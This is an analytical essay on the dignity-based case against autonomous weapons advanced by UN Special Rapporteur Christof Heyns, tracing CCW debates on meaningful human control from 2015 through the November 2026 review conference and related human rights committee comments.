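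The U.S. delegation warned the meeting not to confuse what the law prohibits with what is morally undesirable. It argued that a weapon is generally lawful unless a rule forbids it, and that states could hardly say customary law forbade weapons they had not yet defined. It accepted that dignity was an important part of the discussion, but said the discussion had to take account of the violence to human dignity inherent in armed conflict, whatever the weapon.

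The American argument about existing law is strong, and Heyns partly conceded it in 2017 when he wrote that only a new legal norm could prevent people from losing control over targeting in the long run. The argument about the violence of war is weaker. Humanitarian law forbids torturing prisoners even though war already does terrible things to people, so the general violence of war does not justify a further affront to dignity. In practice the two sides were closer than their arguments suggest. US policy at the time allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets unless senior officials approved.

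### A weapon that would save lives

Canada's delegate asked the panel, "what about the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by the weapons? Wareham records no reply. Heyns had dealt with the problem in his prepared text, however, and called it the central and most difficult question about autonomous weapons. The question is whether states should still reject a fully autonomous weapon if it targets more accurately than any soldier and using it would spare civilians.

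Heyns said that because his mandate was on the right to life, his first inclination was that life should always prevail. After much thought, he had come to think that no right automatically overrides all the others, and that the claim of dignity was strong enough in this case to prevail over the right to life. If fully autonomous weapons could save lives, he said, that was "a benefit we have to do without", because saving some people by letting uncontrolled machines kill others would use those others as a means to an end.

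The point about means and ends is the weakest part of this answer. The army will attack the enemy fighter in any case. If it sends a machine because a machine will kill fewer bystanders, the fighter's death serves the same military purpose as it would if a soldier shot him. If there is a wrong, it must be that no human made the decision, and Heyns still has to show that this matters more than the bystanders' lives.

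Heyns answered more fully in the 2017 article, where he conceded that human compliance with humanitarian law is "appallingly low" and that very many lives might be at stake. But he argued that human rights law does not always require the safest option. It forbids torture even if torturing one prisoner would reveal where a bomb is, and it limits mass surveillance even if more surveillance would expose terrorist plots.

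Heyns also cited a German case that Lin had described to the 2015 meeting. A 2005 law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner before it could hit a building. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because it treated the people on board as objects and settled in advance that they could be sacrificed to save a greater number on the ground. Lin thought the case showed that it is not absurd to rank dignity above security, but he said the parallel with autonomous weapons was not obvious, because using them does not mean sacrificing innocent people. The case concerned passengers who had no part in the hijacking, whereas Heyns's argument is about fighters whom soldiers may lawfully kill. In addition, a human pilot, not a machine, would have fired the missile. The ruling therefore supports Heyns's objection to deciding deaths in advance, but gives little support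 to the idea that a lawful killing is worse when a machine does it.

Heyns also denied that the choice was simply between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity. He argued that even an accurate weapon would make some mistakes, and perhaps nobody could be held responsible for them. Armies might use a weapon that was safe in one setting in settings where it was not. States banned anti-personnel landmines for this reason, although a careful army could sometimes use them lawfully. And if machines did the killing for generations, people would have less reason to prevent wars. These are better replies to Canada, because they suggest that the weapons might not save lives in the long run. But they are predictions that evidence could prove wrong, whereas the argument from dignity was supposed to hold whatever the evidence showed.

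His position may also lead to fewer deaths than it seems to, because he considered many life-saving uses to be under human control. In one of his examples, a military commander is in a building with civilians. An air strike that flattens the building might be lawful if the commander is important enough. A small autonomous weapon could instead enter the building and kill only him. Heyns thought this could qualify as meaningful human control, since a person has identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. The number of deaths his ban would lead to therefore depends on how broadly states define human control. With a broad definition, life and dignity seldom conflict, but the ban also covers fewer weapons.

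### Whether to rely on dignity

Later critics have questioned whether the case for a ban should depend on dignity at all. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names three of them, including the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways. But she concludes that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the concept is too ambiguous to be the only argument for a ban. She would rather combine it with arguments about legal compliance and global security.

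She illustrates the problem with an example from Ulgen, another opponent of the weapons, who objects that certain Hellfire missiles burn their victims' bodies. A missile does that whether or not a person chose the target, so the objection applies equally to weapons under human control. This criticism applies less to Heyns's version, because he objects to the absence of a human decision, and a drone pilot still makes one. His version is more vulnerable to the objection that autonomous weapons differ from existing ones only in degree, since weapons fired from a distance have long separated soldiers from the people they kill.

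*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* takes the opposite view from Sharkey's and argues for emphasising the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, because that principle is less open to "technological fixes". This is true, but if engineers build weapons that distinguish civilians from fighters more reliably than soldiers do, opponents of autonomous weapons will have to rely on dignity just when a ban would lead to the most deaths.

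## April 2016 and after: human control, the call for a ban and what states did

Heyns addressed the CCW for the third time on 14 April 2016, in a session on human rights and ethics. In 2015 he had argued that a fully autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills. Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, reports that Heyns now also considered the dignity of the person who uses such a weapon.

He reasoned that dignity can include taking responsibility for one's own actions. If a soldier activates a weapon but has no meaningful control over it, what it then does is not necessarily the soldier's own action, and this limits the soldier's ability to make "responsible decisions". The argument has the advantage of not depending on whether a lawful target suffers an extra wrong, which Lin had disputed. But the harm to the soldier seems small beside the lives a more accurate weapon might save, and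 some soldiers would accept it willingly. The argument adds something to the case against the weapons but would hardly be enough on its own.

Heyns also called control and accountability two sides of the same coin, restating his 2014 view that accountability follows control. But a person can lose control and still be accountable. A driver who falls asleep and kills someone is accountable for the death, even though he had no control over the car at that moment, because he chose to drive while tired. Marauhn had reasoned similarly about the commander who launches a weapon. Heyns's rule works only if control includes such earlier decisions, and it does not specify how much earlier they may be.

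Heyns denied that a weapon becomes acceptable because it captures people instead of killing them, since capture is still a use of force and raises the same concerns if no human has meaningful control. He and Eliav Lieblich, a law professor in Israel, also worried about police using a weapon programmed for war, because it would apply the looser rules of war in a city at peace.

### Why a power to override may be empty

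Biontino, who chaired the meeting again, said in his opening remarks that views were converging. According to Wareham, one shared view was that states should not delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". Heyns gave a reason to think that the possibility alone is not enough. Machines process information faster than people, and people have become used to relying on their recommendations. He warned that even a supervisor with enough time to override a machine might let it fire because the stakes are so high.

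Suppose a warship's computer identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and gives an officer ten seconds to cancel the shot. The computer was right in every exercise, and if the officer cancels wrongly, the ship may sink. Most officers would let it fire, so their power to intervene makes little difference to what happens.

Acheson concluded that people need meaningful control over analysing and selecting targets as well as over each attack. It is unclear from the notes whether Heyns drew this conclusion himself, though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the same demand at the meeting. When software proposes targets and a human approves them, the human may control each attack without controlling how targets are selected. For example, if an officer authorises strikes on a list of fifty buildings, with one minute for each and no way to tell why the software chose it, a human has approved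 every attack but the software has in effect selected the targets. Such software is not an autonomous weapon by Heyns's definition, because a human intervenes before each strike. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it, although his warning about deference fully applies.

Deferring to a computer is sometimes sensible, since it may be better than an officer at telling a lorry from a bus. Heyns's warning is stronger for questions of value, such as whether destroying the lorry justifies killing two bystanders. Pablo Kalmanovitz, of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, told the same session that programming might settle such questions in advance. Militarily advanced countries could build in their preference for protecting their own soldiers, and greater harm to civilians would then count as proportionate. An officer who defers to the weapon adopts that preference without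 weighing it.

The US delegation disagreed that day, saying that ethical conduct would "depend less on the inherent nature of a technology" than on how humans might use it, and that machines had already helped soldiers identify targets accurately and take more time before firing. Acheson answered that 90 per cent of the people killed by US drone strikes over one five-month period were not the intended targets, a figure Amnesty International had taken from documents published in *The Intercept*. But human crews operate those drones and decide when to fire, so the figure is at least as much a reason for concern about human decisions as about the technology.

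Heyns partly judged technology by its use, since he had accepted a computer that times the shots of snipers who have already chosen their targets. He objected to use without human control. His dispute with the United States was therefore mostly about remedies. The United States wanted to regulate how commanders use a weapon, while a ban would stop states from having certain weapons.

### From a moratorium to a ban

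On 4 February 2016, two months before the meeting, Heyns and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association, issued a joint report to the Human Rights Council on the proper management of assemblies, such as demonstrations. They wrote that police who use advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". They also recommended that "autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", wording that is not limited to policing.

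Heyns repeated his call for a ban in Geneva in April 2016. He had already made it there in 2015, but since then two Special Rapporteurs had put it to the Council in a formal report. Unlike the moratorium he had proposed in 2013, a ban would be permanent and rest on a treaty. But it would cover only weapons without meaningful human control, whereas the moratorium applied to every weapon that met his definition. A state could accept the ban and keep most of its weapons by arguing that humans controlled them.

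By the end of the meeting, Wareham counted fourteen states in favour of a ban, including new supporters Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua. The Netherlands accepted Heyns's standard of meaningful human control and did not support deploying weapons that lacked it, but it could not support the moratorium he proposed. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said that the phrase "meaningful human control" had "gained some traction" but did not answer the technological, legal and moral questions. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

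The participants agreed to recommend that the CCW's review conference in December consider setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Their recommendations mention "appropriate human involvement", which Biontino described as bringing together the American phrase and "meaningful human control". This wording is weaker than either, since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it or exercising much judgement.

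### What human rights bodies did with the argument

In 2017, after his term as Special Rapporteur, Heyns joined the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, the Committee concluded that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. It applied this to both war and peace, and cited uncertainty about legal responsibility among its concerns.

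The Committee, like Heyns in 2013, put the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. But it would allow a state to use a weapon it had proved lawful, whereas Heyns held that even a weapon that kills only lawful targets should not decide whom to kill. The comment fully supports his position only if the right to life itself requires a human decision, which the Committee did not say outright. The members adopted the comment together, so it cannot be read as Heyns's personal view.

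General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, is stricter, and Heyns was the Committee member responsible for drafting it. It rules out, without exception, policing assemblies with fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. The Committee thus made the recommendation from Heyns and Kiai part of its interpretation of a treaty. General comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does, and this one covers only assemblies.

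The UN General Assembly also took up autonomous weapons, partly to discuss matters that the CCW had neglected. It convened informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which UNODA describes as open to all member states, including those outside the CCW. The programme had sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations but none on human rights as such, although Heyns had first brought autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council twelve years earlier. Austria and the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, held a lunchtime event on human rights, with a new report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

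### The experts' draft

The CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the GGE by its first decision, according to the United Nations (2025). Over the years, delegations' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant writing provisions that an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired this work from 2024, kept the provisions in a draft that he revised between rounds of talks.

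The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as it stood on 18 December, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for human control. Under the draft, states needed such control to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. This reason is narrower than Heyns's, since he wanted a human decision even where a weapon broke no rule. If control is only a means to compliance, a state can argue that a sufficiently reliable weapon needs little of it. The draft also called for "due regard for ethical considerations", but did not explain what that required.

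The draft defined the weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and allowed their use within limits, so it did not reserve the choice of targets for humans. A human had to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they related to the effects of those functions. States had to restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They also had to prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it or have it disable itself. Heyns had proposed limits on time and area in 2014. But the draft prohibited only weapons or uses that would breach humanitarian law, including attacks whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as that law requires.

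The draft asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, "as much as possible". It also asked for training and for interfaces that people can understand. These might help the officer on the warship see why the computer classified the aircraft as hostile, though the officer would still have only ten seconds.

The provisions on accountability started from the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and required states to ensure that individuals were accountable. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), but insisted, as Heyns had, that accountability was possible only with meaningful human control. The draft did not create a new crime or change what a prosecutor must prove, so the commander in the invented drone case could still defend herself by saying that she had not foreseen the families on the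 road. States disagreed about whether such cases required new law. Some wanted new rules to bridge supposed gaps in accountability, in den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint. Russia and the United States thought existing law was enough.

Heyns's objection to the word "lethal" had some effect, or at least others came to share it. Switzerland asked in 2016 whether the word was necessary. The drafters kept it but specified that a weapon was not excluded from the definition just because states could use it without killing anyone.

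### September 2026

Before the group's final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the latest draft for reflecting areas where states had converged. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty asked delegates on 1 September to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. She wanted the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". She also valued the draft's reference to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law, because that wording left room for human rights law. She said a prohibition on weapons that target people could wait for negotiations.

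The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September but actually early on Saturday, after in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version no longer mentioned ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate gave a similar account at a preparatory meeting the following week, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a transcript of that meeting.

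Removing ethics took away the most obvious place for an argument from dignity. Heyns's concern about unpredictability was somewhat better represented, because in den Bosch told the same meeting that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

Accounts of the applicable law differ. Human Rights Watch says the final version refers only to humanitarian law, whereas in den Bosch spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". His phrase is broader because human rights law continues to apply in war, as Heyns had told the CCW in 2014. On either account, the provisions do not cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime.

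In den Bosch and Turkey's delegate both referred to "control and human judgment". Docherty had wanted to avoid this word order because "human" then describes only the judgement. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. A week later Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes, which is far from what Heyns meant by a positive duty.

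One clarification, which In den Bosch gave on the last day, did come close to Heyns's argument about selecting targets. It concerned when a weapon counts as autonomous for the purposes of the report. If the people planning an attack choose a particular group of targets, such as one military formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon meets the definition. In the invented case, an order to destroy any military lorry in the valley specifies only a category, so the drone would count as autonomous. This distinction determines which weapons the report covers, but not which of them states may use.

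### The review conference of November 2026

The group left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Weapons had also changed since 2016, when at least sixteen states told the expert meeting that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said such drones had been used in combat in a few cases but were not yet widely used.

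Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday evening, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

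Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, similarly reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. It gives the parties a target date of 2028 and a task beyond discussion, but any one of them can still block the instrument or keep it from being binding.

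Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider leaving the CCW and starting a separate process. Wareham had raised this possibility in 2016 and pointed to two precedents. After the CCW adopted only weak rules on anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada began talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act in 2006, and those talks produced a convention in 2008. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise write a treaty without Russia's consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States and Israel have not joined either of the earlier treaties.
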